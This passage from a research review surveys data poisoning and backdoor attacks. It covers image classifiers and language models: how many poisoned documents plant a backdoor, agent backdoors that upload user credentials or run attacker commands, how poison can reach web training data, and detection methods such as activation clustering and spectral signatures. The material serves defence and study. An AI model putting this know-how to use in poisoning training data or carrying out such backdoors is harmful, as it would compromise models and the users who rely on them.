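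The single-image baseline of 72.9% is well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported. Pengfei He and colleagues attribute the difference to training length, because the earlier victim models trained for only 40 epochs. Success also depends on the training recipe. Mix-up, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reduced Sleeper Agent's success from 91.8% to 69.7% and SAPA's from 97.1% to 76.5%.

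Additional surrogates still help when an attack uses SAPA. Using eight surrogates instead of one raised single-image success from 80.0% to 87.1%, but took ten times the computing time.

### Published attacks under common conditions

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* retests four early attacks, with 100 trials per condition and randomly drawn targets and classes. Two are feature collision and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. The third, convex polytope, also targets a single image. It places several poisoned images around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The fourth, the hidden-trigger attack, applies feature collision to images with a patch. The first row of the table copies the original set-ups, and each later row changes one condition.

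| Condition | Feature collision (%) | Convex polytope (%) | Label-consistent (%) | Hidden trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard SGD and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim architecture differs from surrogate | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

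SGD is gradient descent on mini-batches, here with momentum. The paper's main text gives 19% rather than 12% for convex polytope in that row. Two unchanged figures don't measure robustness, because convex polytope already used a ResNet-18 and the label-consistent attack already used different architectures for crafting and training.

Ordinary augmentation and a standard optimiser, which developers use anyway, weaken all four attacks. The single-image attacks also depend on the exact target photograph. When the testers flipped it horizontally, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%.

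In the benchmark's main test of training from scratch, the attacker can alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and uses a ResNet-18 surrogate to craft them. Gradient matching succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 victims, but only 25% of MobileNetV2s and 8% of VGG11s (an older, plainer design). None of the other five attacks exceeded 4% on any of the three architectures. The ranking differed on TinyImageNet when the victim and surrogate shared an architecture. There, a refinement of convex polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, with 25 trials each.

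An equal poison rate doesn't make attack results comparable if the training sets differ in size. One test held the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the label-consistent attack's rose from 6% to 92%.

### Steering training with clean data

A data-only attacker can't choose the order in which the model sees the training examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls only that order. This attacker doesn't add or change any data but has to control the data pipeline, for example the file system, the disk or the program that draws the random batches.

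Order matters because each gradient depends on where the previous step left the model. If batches 1 and 2 have gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$, $H_2$ at the starting point $\theta$, two steps of size $\eta$ lead to approximately

$$\theta - \eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1.$$

In the reverse order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at $\theta = 0.5$, and the step size is 0.1. If the first batch's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the second's is $2(\theta-1)^2$, the parameter ends at 0.67 in the first order and 0.63 in the reverse order. Such differences matter little on a bowl-shaped loss surface, where every path leads to about the same minimum, but on a surface with many basins they can accumulate and lead to a different minimum.

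Shumailov and colleagues first kept the batches intact and sorted them by their loss on a surrogate model. Changing only their order cut the trained model's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, although its training accuracy was above 99%. The same reordering had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles.

Besides reordering the data, their backdoor attack chooses which clean images go into each batch and may repeat or omit some. The attacker privately adds a trigger to some images, computes their gradient for the wrong label, and samples 300 candidate batches of unaltered images. The victim then trains on the batch whose gradient is closest to that one, so the attack matches gradients by selecting images rather than changing their pixels.

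The test used a VGG16 network that had already trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs. With a flag-like trigger and batches of 32, the attack success rate averaged 91% when the attacker could compute the victim's own gradients and 56% when the attacker had only a surrogate. It was 11% without an attack, about the rate of guessing, and 99.7% with triggered, falsely labelled images. When the attacker used the victim's gradients, clean accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for normal training. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, succeeded only 34% of the time with the victim's gradients and 18% with a surrogate. Both triggers affect about 30% of the image, and results varied widely between target classes.

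Clean photographs, if selected and ordered suitably, can produce the gradient steps that lead to a backdoored model. Random sampling normally prevents this because the batches' deviations from the full gradient average out. Repeating some images also changes the loss that training minimises, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of chance alone. And because the attack ends with chosen batches, the results don't establish that the model would keep the backdoor if ordinary training continued. They do make it unlikely that the data alone determine which minimum a deep network reaches.

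### How well crafted poison transfers

Crafted poison works fairly reliably on a model trained from new random weights, but much less reliably on one with a different architecture. The most thorough recent test of the first case is *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight ResNet-18s from new random weights for each of the 900 combinations. The attacker knew the clean data, the architecture and the training method, and altered 1% of the training images.

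The average success rate was 78.94%. If every combination had that chance of success, about 15% would succeed in all eight runs and about 1% in three or fewer. The actual figures were 58.67% and 17.44%. Random starts and batch orders therefore explain only part of the variation, and much depends on the particular image and label. The victim models trained for only 40 epochs, which probably favours the attacker, given He and colleagues' finding about longer training.

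Xu and colleagues tried to predict which targets are hard to attack by counting how often clean models classify an image correctly over many epochs and random starts. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest counts and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Part of this gap may come from images that received the attacker's label without any poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave that label in 1,135 of 9,000 cases, and Xu and colleagues mention removing these only for a later comparison. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between the count and attack success was only −0.144, and on TinyImageNet the count did not reliably predict success.

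To test the poison on new architectures, He and colleagues crafted it on a ResNet-18 with a pixel limit of 16, then trained four kinds of victim model on the poisoned data. One was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They started it from pretrained weights.

| Victim | One image (%) | One image, SAPA (%) | Backdoor (%) | Backdoor, SAPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
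| ResNet-18 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5 | 75.2 | 30.2 | 37.6 |
| VGG11 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 31.9 | 37.4 |
| Vision transformer | 36.2 | 41.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |

SAPA helps in every row but recovers little of the effectiveness the backdoor loses when the architecture changes. The backdoor figures are uncertain because He and colleagues report 94.3% for SAPA on VGG11 in another table, under what seem to be the same conditions. Crafting that poison on a VGG11 would explain the difference, but they state that they crafted all their poison on ResNet-18s.

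An attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture can craft the poisoned examples on several architectures at once. In the benchmark's transfer-learning test, with 100 poisoned images among 2,500, this raised feature collision's success rate on unfamiliar networks from 5% to 33% but lowered it on the known network from 59% to 40%.

Evidence for language models is newer and less direct. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their crafted texts carried over between models of different sizes, and that larger surrogates worked better. On a victim with 135 million parameters, the p-value was about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size and about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ with a surrogate of 1.4 billion parameters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies how to choose poisoned examples rather than craft them. For the backdoors it labels refusal and compliance, many sets chosen using LLaMA-3-8B,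 an open model with 8 billion parameters, also beat random sets on average across nine other models. Results were mixed for a third backdoor, command, and the attacker often had to choose a set for the particular model. The paper compares sets by their loss on triggered inputs, and neither this loss nor the p-values above measure the attack success rate.

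## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Most of the attacks so far poisoned a fixed share of the training set, usually 1%. That is 500 images on CIFAR-10, but for a language model it can be more text than an attacker could plant. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 7 billion parameters by poisoning only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the mostly web-based text from which a model first learns to predict words. Souly and colleagues point out that this work used the same amount of text for every model size. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage, they would have to plant more documents for each new generation of models, and the largest models would be the safest.

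Manoj and Blum's theorem suggested otherwise, but it gives no usable number for a large network.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a study of how to split a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The attacker controls only these documents. The team repeated each setup with three random seeds.

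The table compares the two kinds of budget at the standard ratio. The last column uses the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | 250 documents as a share of tokens (%) | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 | 0.0035 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 0.0011 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003 | 83,000 |
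| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016 | 155,000 |

The main attack makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 50, tokens are about as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely ones. They gave each model 300 unseen text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. The text became noticeably worse when the trigger raised perplexity by roughly 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size and amount of training data.

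This comparison alone doesn't rule out some growth in the number of poisoned documents needed. With only three counts tested, a requirement that rose from 120 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest would have produced the same successes and failures. The learning curves are more informative because, at any point in training, all the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor appeared at similar points for all of them. With 500 poisoned documents, the models' ranges across seeds overlapped throughout training.

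Earlier experiments on image models had suggested this. In one that held the poison rate fixed, the label-consistent attack became far more successful as the dataset grew. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. At a fixed rate, success rose quickly once the dataset contained enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. The paper credits Carlini and Terzis (2022) with the idea that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples.

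### Density, timing and decay

Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their further tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway snapshot and added examples of the second backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

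The density of poisoned examples in each batch had a smaller effect. When poisoned batches contained more of them, the model needed more in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that all the examples in a batch contribute to the same step. They did not test this explanation directly. The effect should hardly matter for poison scattered across the web, because two poisoned documents would rarely land in the same batch.

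In another test they trained three snapshots of Pythia, taken 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its original run of 143,000, on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. An attacker who can only tamper with the data could not arrange all-poison batches, but the test isolates the effect of earlier clean training. At the same step size, four batches were enough for all three models to learn the backdoor well, so having seen four times as much clean data gave no protection. Four batches of 1,024 examples come to about 4,000. The dense packing of the poison explains part of the gap between 4,000 and 250, and the behaviour is also different, so 250 is not a general constant.

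When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the poison, attack success slowly fell. The rate of decline varied across the three poison mixtures they compared, with no clear pattern. For the latest snapshot, after five poisoned batches, the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in clean training lowered attack success by about the same number of percentage points. The backdoor also became more precise. Just after poisoning, the model responded to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. An attacker whose documents appear early in training therefore ends up with a weaker backdoor that is harder to set off by accident.

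### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows pretraining, is much shorter, and turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the data contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

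They also searched for a formula that fits these runs. With $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it is

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, according to the formula. A hundredfold increase in clean data therefore raises the number needed by only about four. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit about as well, so extrapolating from this one to much larger datasets is risky.

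GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved similarly when researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The developer's step size mattered more than the amount of data. In the smallest dataset, cutting the step size to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

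These results apply to poison mixed evenly through the data. When all the poison came first in the Llama runs, clean training eventually brought attack success close to zero. When it came last, 100 or more examples worked well at a constant step size but failed if the step size shrank towards zero by the end of training, as it does in many training recipes.

### Why clean data may fail to dilute the poison

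The two-weight model gives a simple reason why the count could matter more than the share. In that model, the input $x_2$ is 1 only when the trigger is present, and the backdoored minimum is at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -2$. Suppose training takes one example at a time, the clean examples keep $w_1$ at 1, and each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between $w_2$ and −2. After $m$ poisoned examples,

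$$w_2 = -2\,(1 - 0.99^{m}).$$

A triggered input from class +1 has the score $1 + w_2$, so the prediction flips once $w_2$ drops below −1. That requires $0.99^m < \tfrac{1}{2}$, which first holds at $m = 69$ poisoned examples. Clean examples have $x_2 = 0$ and therefore no gradient along $w_2$, so the number is the same whether the training set contains a thousand clean examples or a billion. Doubling the step size, so that each poisoned example closes 2% of the gap, lowers it to 35.

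This result is consistent with the earlier one, in which the same model learned the backdoor ten times more slowly when the poison rate was ten times lower. Every step in that earlier case used the whole dataset, so a lower poison rate made each step move $w_2$ less. In this case, training goes through the data once, so a larger clean set adds steps, but the model still trains on every poisoned example. If a developer collected more data but kept the number of steps fixed, training would use fewer of the poisoned examples, and the poison rate would matter again.

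Forgetting also makes the size of the clean set matter. Suppose $w_2$ shrinks by one part in a million with every clean example, because of weight decay or because clean text happens to push against it. If a fraction $r$ of $w_2$ survives from one poisoned example to the next, then right after the $m$-th one

$$w_2 = -0.02\;\frac{1-(0.99\,r)^m}{1-0.99\,r}.$$

| Clean examples between two poisoned ones | Poisoned examples needed |
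|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 245 |
| 11,000 | The prediction never flips |

The count hardly changes over much of this range, then rises sharply. Beyond about 10,150 clean examples, $w_2$ loses more between two poisoned examples than the next one can restore. Souly and colleagues measured decay in real models too, so a constant count could hold across the whole range of sizes they tested and still fail for much sparser poison. But the decay in a real network was logarithmic, which is gentler than the toy model's exponential decay, and larger models may learn more from each example. The toy model can't predict where a limit would lie or whether developers will ever reach it. It also doesn't explain the effect of density, since two poisoned examples in one small step push $w_2$ almost exactly as far as they would in two separate steps.

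Unlike a backdoor, poison that only lowers a model's general quality competes directly with the clean examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the rise in perplexity on clean text as an approximate power law in the poison rate. This is compatible with a backdoor needing a constant number of poisoned examples, because the paper measures overall damage rather than backdoor success.

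### Harder behaviours and later training

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that a tester can measure as soon as pretraining ends. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether their backdoors would last through realistic later training stages. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, making it much smaller than leading commercial systems. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 test more harmful behaviour in agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer.

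Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned an agent to behave normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to upload the user's credentials alongside each requested task. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and so has far more control than a data supplier. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

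No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poison rate. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues. The threshold is roughly ten times higher than the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two studies differ in model, training method, behaviour and success criterion, so the gap can't be attributed to the harder behaviour alone.

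Near the threshold, attack success depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. One would expect this spread if many minima fit the training data about equally well but differ in how far the model has generalised the rule.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how selective the backdoor was. When at least half the examples were clean, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When most were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. The models learned from clean data when to leave the behaviour out, so an attacker gains nothing by filling a small dataset with poisoned examples.

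Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only add documents to the pretraining text. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into working agents through three clean stages of later training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered request and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command, a measure that favors the attacker.

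With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs. The table shows the results for a trigger made of rare characters, with a dash for each combination that has no result.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | 250 documents (%) | 2,500 documents (%) | 50,000 documents (%) | About 500,000 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 | 0.0 | – | 20.8 | – |
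| 4 billion | 100 | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

This limits how far the figure of 250 generalizes, though the two studies aren't fully comparable. The poison rates that Hu and colleagues report imply documents of about 200 tokens, so roughly 2,100 of them contain as much text as 250 of the longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. Even with 2,500 of the shorter documents, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests in this test, and on only 0.07% when Hu and colleagues counted single attempts. The studies also differ in their later training stages, and a later section covers how well backdoors survive those stages.

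The results don't rise consistently with either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, while the larger model, trained on more clean text, reached 0.8%, which is consistent with dilution. But when Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, its average was only 4.0%, even though the poisoned share was also higher. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and in the repeated runs at a rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter model varied from 3.8% to 20.0% depending on the seed. The table therefore can't show whether count or share matters more for this behaviour.

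The style of the poisoned documents made a larger and more consistent difference. At a 0.1% rate, with a type of file path containing a company's name as the trigger, the backdoor worked 92.7% of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model when the documents were ordinary prose stating that the trigger calls for the command, but only 3.2% of the time when they were sample conversations that acted out the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model the behaviour as a fact, which later training on conversations does not correct. A poison count is therefore meaningful only for a particular behaviour, trigger and style of document.

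### How strong the trigger must be

When data becomes plentiful and poison rare, an attacker can also compensate with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate the trade-off for a model small enough to solve exactly. The data and the attack are set up much as in Flynn and colleagues' analysis. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction and flips the labels. With classes of equal size, the poison rate is half of $\pi$. The trigger is just as strong in use as in training. The model, called a quadratic neuron, adds a squared term to the score of a linear classifier:

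$$f(x) = c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u^{\top}x)^2 + w^{\top}x$$

It predicts the class from the sign of $f(x)$. The direction $u$ is the feature that the neuron detects.

If the features are fixed before training and unrelated to the trigger, $\beta$ is zero and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. Poisoning then tilts the weights against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the tilt changes its score in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this product constant as the poison gets rarer, the attacker needs

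$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

If the neuron can learn its feature, $u$ lines up with the trigger. The poison then gives the quadratic term a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. On a triggered input the squared feature is itself proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$, and the attacker needs only

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned features.

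The paper's limiting formulas also give the trigger size needed for 90% attack success against a classifier with 93% clean accuracy. At $\pi = 1\%$, the trigger has to shift an input by about 25 standard deviations of the data's natural variation with fixed features and 6 with learned ones. At $\pi = 0.01\%$, the shift has to be about 251 standard deviations with fixed features and 19 with learned ones. With either kind of features, the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of $\pi$, so it is negligible at these rates.

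Because the distance is in standard deviations, a trigger of a given physical size works best in the direction where clean data vary least, as Flynn and colleagues also found. (The discussion in Seddik and Seddik's paper gives the opposite advice, but their formula for trigger strength contains the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes low-variance directions cheaper.)

Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on synthetic data and on points drawn from bell curves fitted to three image datasets, with poison rates $\pi$ between 1% and 36%. The fitted exponents were close to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. These experiments tested the same idealised model, at poison rates thousands of times higher than those in language-model pretraining. A weaker trigger also worked on a small neural network when its features could change during training, which suggests that the effect has the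 same direction in models larger than a single neuron.

They present the theory as a counterpart to the constant count that Souly and colleagues found. It is compatible with that result but does not predict it. If the count stays fixed while the data grow, the poisoned fraction $\pi$ falls in proportion. Between the 600-million and 13-billion-parameter models it fell by a factor of about 22. Under the theory, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times stronger to make up for that with learned features, or 4.7 times stronger with fixed ones. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for the larger models, and the attack worked equally well. Both findings can be true if the trigger phrase was more than strong enough to begin with, which is plausible for a string that never occurs in ordinary text. In that case, the count stayed constant because the trigger had strength to spare, not because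 of the theory's exponent.

The calculation also assumes unlimited data, with $\pi$ as a proportion rather than a count, and solves for the exact minimum of the loss. It therefore can't show how many poisoned examples or training steps a model needs to reach that minimum. Seddik and Seddik leave finite samples to future work.

### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

A backdoor attack that needs a few hundred documents is practical only if an outsider can get them into a training set. The best-known study of this problem, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), identified two ways to do so.

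Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would have cost roughly $60. A dataset's maintainers can prevent this by publishing a checksum for each file, so that users can discard any file that has changed since it was collected. Checksums don't help if the file was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it.

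Attackers can also poison text that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues summarise an estimate that an attacker might control up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. These figures imply that Wikipedia makes up around 4% of Dolma. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the first measures text and the second counts documents. Still, an attacker who needs to poison a percentage of the data could probably get much less of it from Wikipedia now, while one who needs 250 documents would hardly be affected.

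Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, and specifically at comments that visitors leave on other people's pages. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many pretraining datasets, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept the poison in 71.9% of cases. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training set is therefore

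$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Only about 6,000 of those 190,000 pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting. They used the same approach to rule out online advertisements, because the extracted text doesn't include their content.

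The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. It counts every page with a comment system as open to poison, although many sites moderate comments or require an account. The test comments averaged 38 words, but Souly and colleagues used documents with at least 400 tokens of gibberish each and did not test whether 250 much shorter texts would be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in natural prose. Hu and colleagues also got their best results with documents in natural prose, but did not test whether the poison would survive rewriting.

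All three research groups worked on their own copies of the data. Their results are relevant to whether such an attack is feasible, but they don't show whether anyone has carried one out against a deployed model.

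## Detecting poisoned examples in the training data

A developer who can't keep outsiders from contributing data can still search the data for poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues did this by sorting images by their loss, but their test needed a trusted set of images and worked because the poisoned images had false labels. Most of the methods in this section train a model on the suspect data and use it to find examples that look out of place.

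### Clusters in the last hidden layer

A network trained on stickered stop signs falsely labeled as speed-limit signs gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer. They assume the attacker can alter training examples and labels but not the training procedure. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the 2017 attack.)

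The developer trains the network on the whole untrusted set, then runs every training example through it and records the activations. For each label separately, the developer compresses the activations to 10 numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the group with the nearest average. On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, this sorted 99.97% of examples correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method sorted every example correctly on road signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, and on film reviews with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

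K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Bryant Chen and colleagues compare three rules for this decision, one of which flags a group that is much smaller than the other. But clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30, almost the same as one poisoned class of road signs, which split 71 to 29. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. The scores overlapped slightly, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

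Under the most reliable rule, the developer trains a new model without the suspected group and uses it to classify that group. The new model's predictions matched the training labels for at most 5% of the examples in poisoned groups, compared with at least 57% in clean groups. It usually assigned the poisoned examples to their original class, so the developer can also use its predictions to correct the labels. On MNIST with a third of the data poisoned, training on the corrected examples removed the backdoor in 14 epochs, while retraining from scratch took 80.

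### The direction in which a class varies most

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by a single direction in feature space. Their attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm but can only supply data. The developer trains a model and takes the features $R(x)$ of every example in a class from a late layer. Subtracting the class average $\bar R$ centres them. The top singular vector $v$ of the centred features is the direction in which they vary most, and each example's score is

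$$\big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores from each class and retrains from scratch.

This works if the poisoned examples account for much of the variation in their class. Let $\varepsilon_y$ be the poisoned share of class $y$, and $\Delta$ the difference between the average clean and average poisoned features. The covariance of the mixed class is

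$$(1-\varepsilon_y)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon_y\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon_y(1-\varepsilon_y)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variance along $\Delta$. Suppose each group's standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, and their averages are $10\sigma$ apart. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the extra variance is $4.75\sigma^2$, so $v$ points mostly along $\Delta$ and the poisoned examples score highest. If only 0.1% is poisoned, the extra variance is $0.1\sigma^2$. Then $v$ probably follows natural variation in the data, and the developer removes clean examples instead.

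Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups when $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon_y$. Meeting this condition takes a gap of about $11\sigma$ at a 5% share and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the best constant.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the covariance formula. Adding triggered planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest became 1,207, close to the old maximum, as expected if the poison had added one new direction with a larger singular value than the natural ones. Raw pixels showed no usable signal.

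In their main tests, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small triggers to a class of 5,000. With 500, the method missed at most 7. With 250, it usually missed 10 or fewer, but in the worst case it missed 57. The backdoor in that case had worked on only 74% of triggered images, and retraining still reduced this to 2%, presumably because 57 images were too few to install it again. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean features more varied.

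The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class because the target class is unknown. With a limit of 500, it would discard 7,500 of 50,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where every attack tested had a 100% success rate, even at a poison rate of 1%.

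### Poison that belongs to its class

Bryant Chen and colleagues say their detection method works because poisoned examples resemble the class they came from, which the network has learned to tell apart from the target class. This explanation does not apply to clean-label attacks, where the poisoned examples come from the target class itself.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested several defences against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of one class (1% of the training set). Narcissus uses an optimised trigger, while the three Wicked attacks use fixed triggers but choose which images to poison. The SPECTRE defence refines spectral signatures by first rescaling the features using a robust estimate of the clean data's covariance, so that natural variation is less likely to hide the poison. The table shows attack success rates after each defence.

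| Attack | No defence (%) | Activation clustering (%) | SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Wicked, stamped patch | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Wicked, blended pattern | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 |
| Wicked, SIG pattern | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

Activation clustering had almost no effect on the Wicked attacks. It stopped Narcissus, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The trigger matters as well as the label. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean features also separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

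### Examples that the model learns too quickly

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) looks for examples whose loss falls early in training, whereas Turner and colleagues look for examples with high loss. A model trained on the poisoned examples can learn the trigger quickly, so its loss on them falls early.

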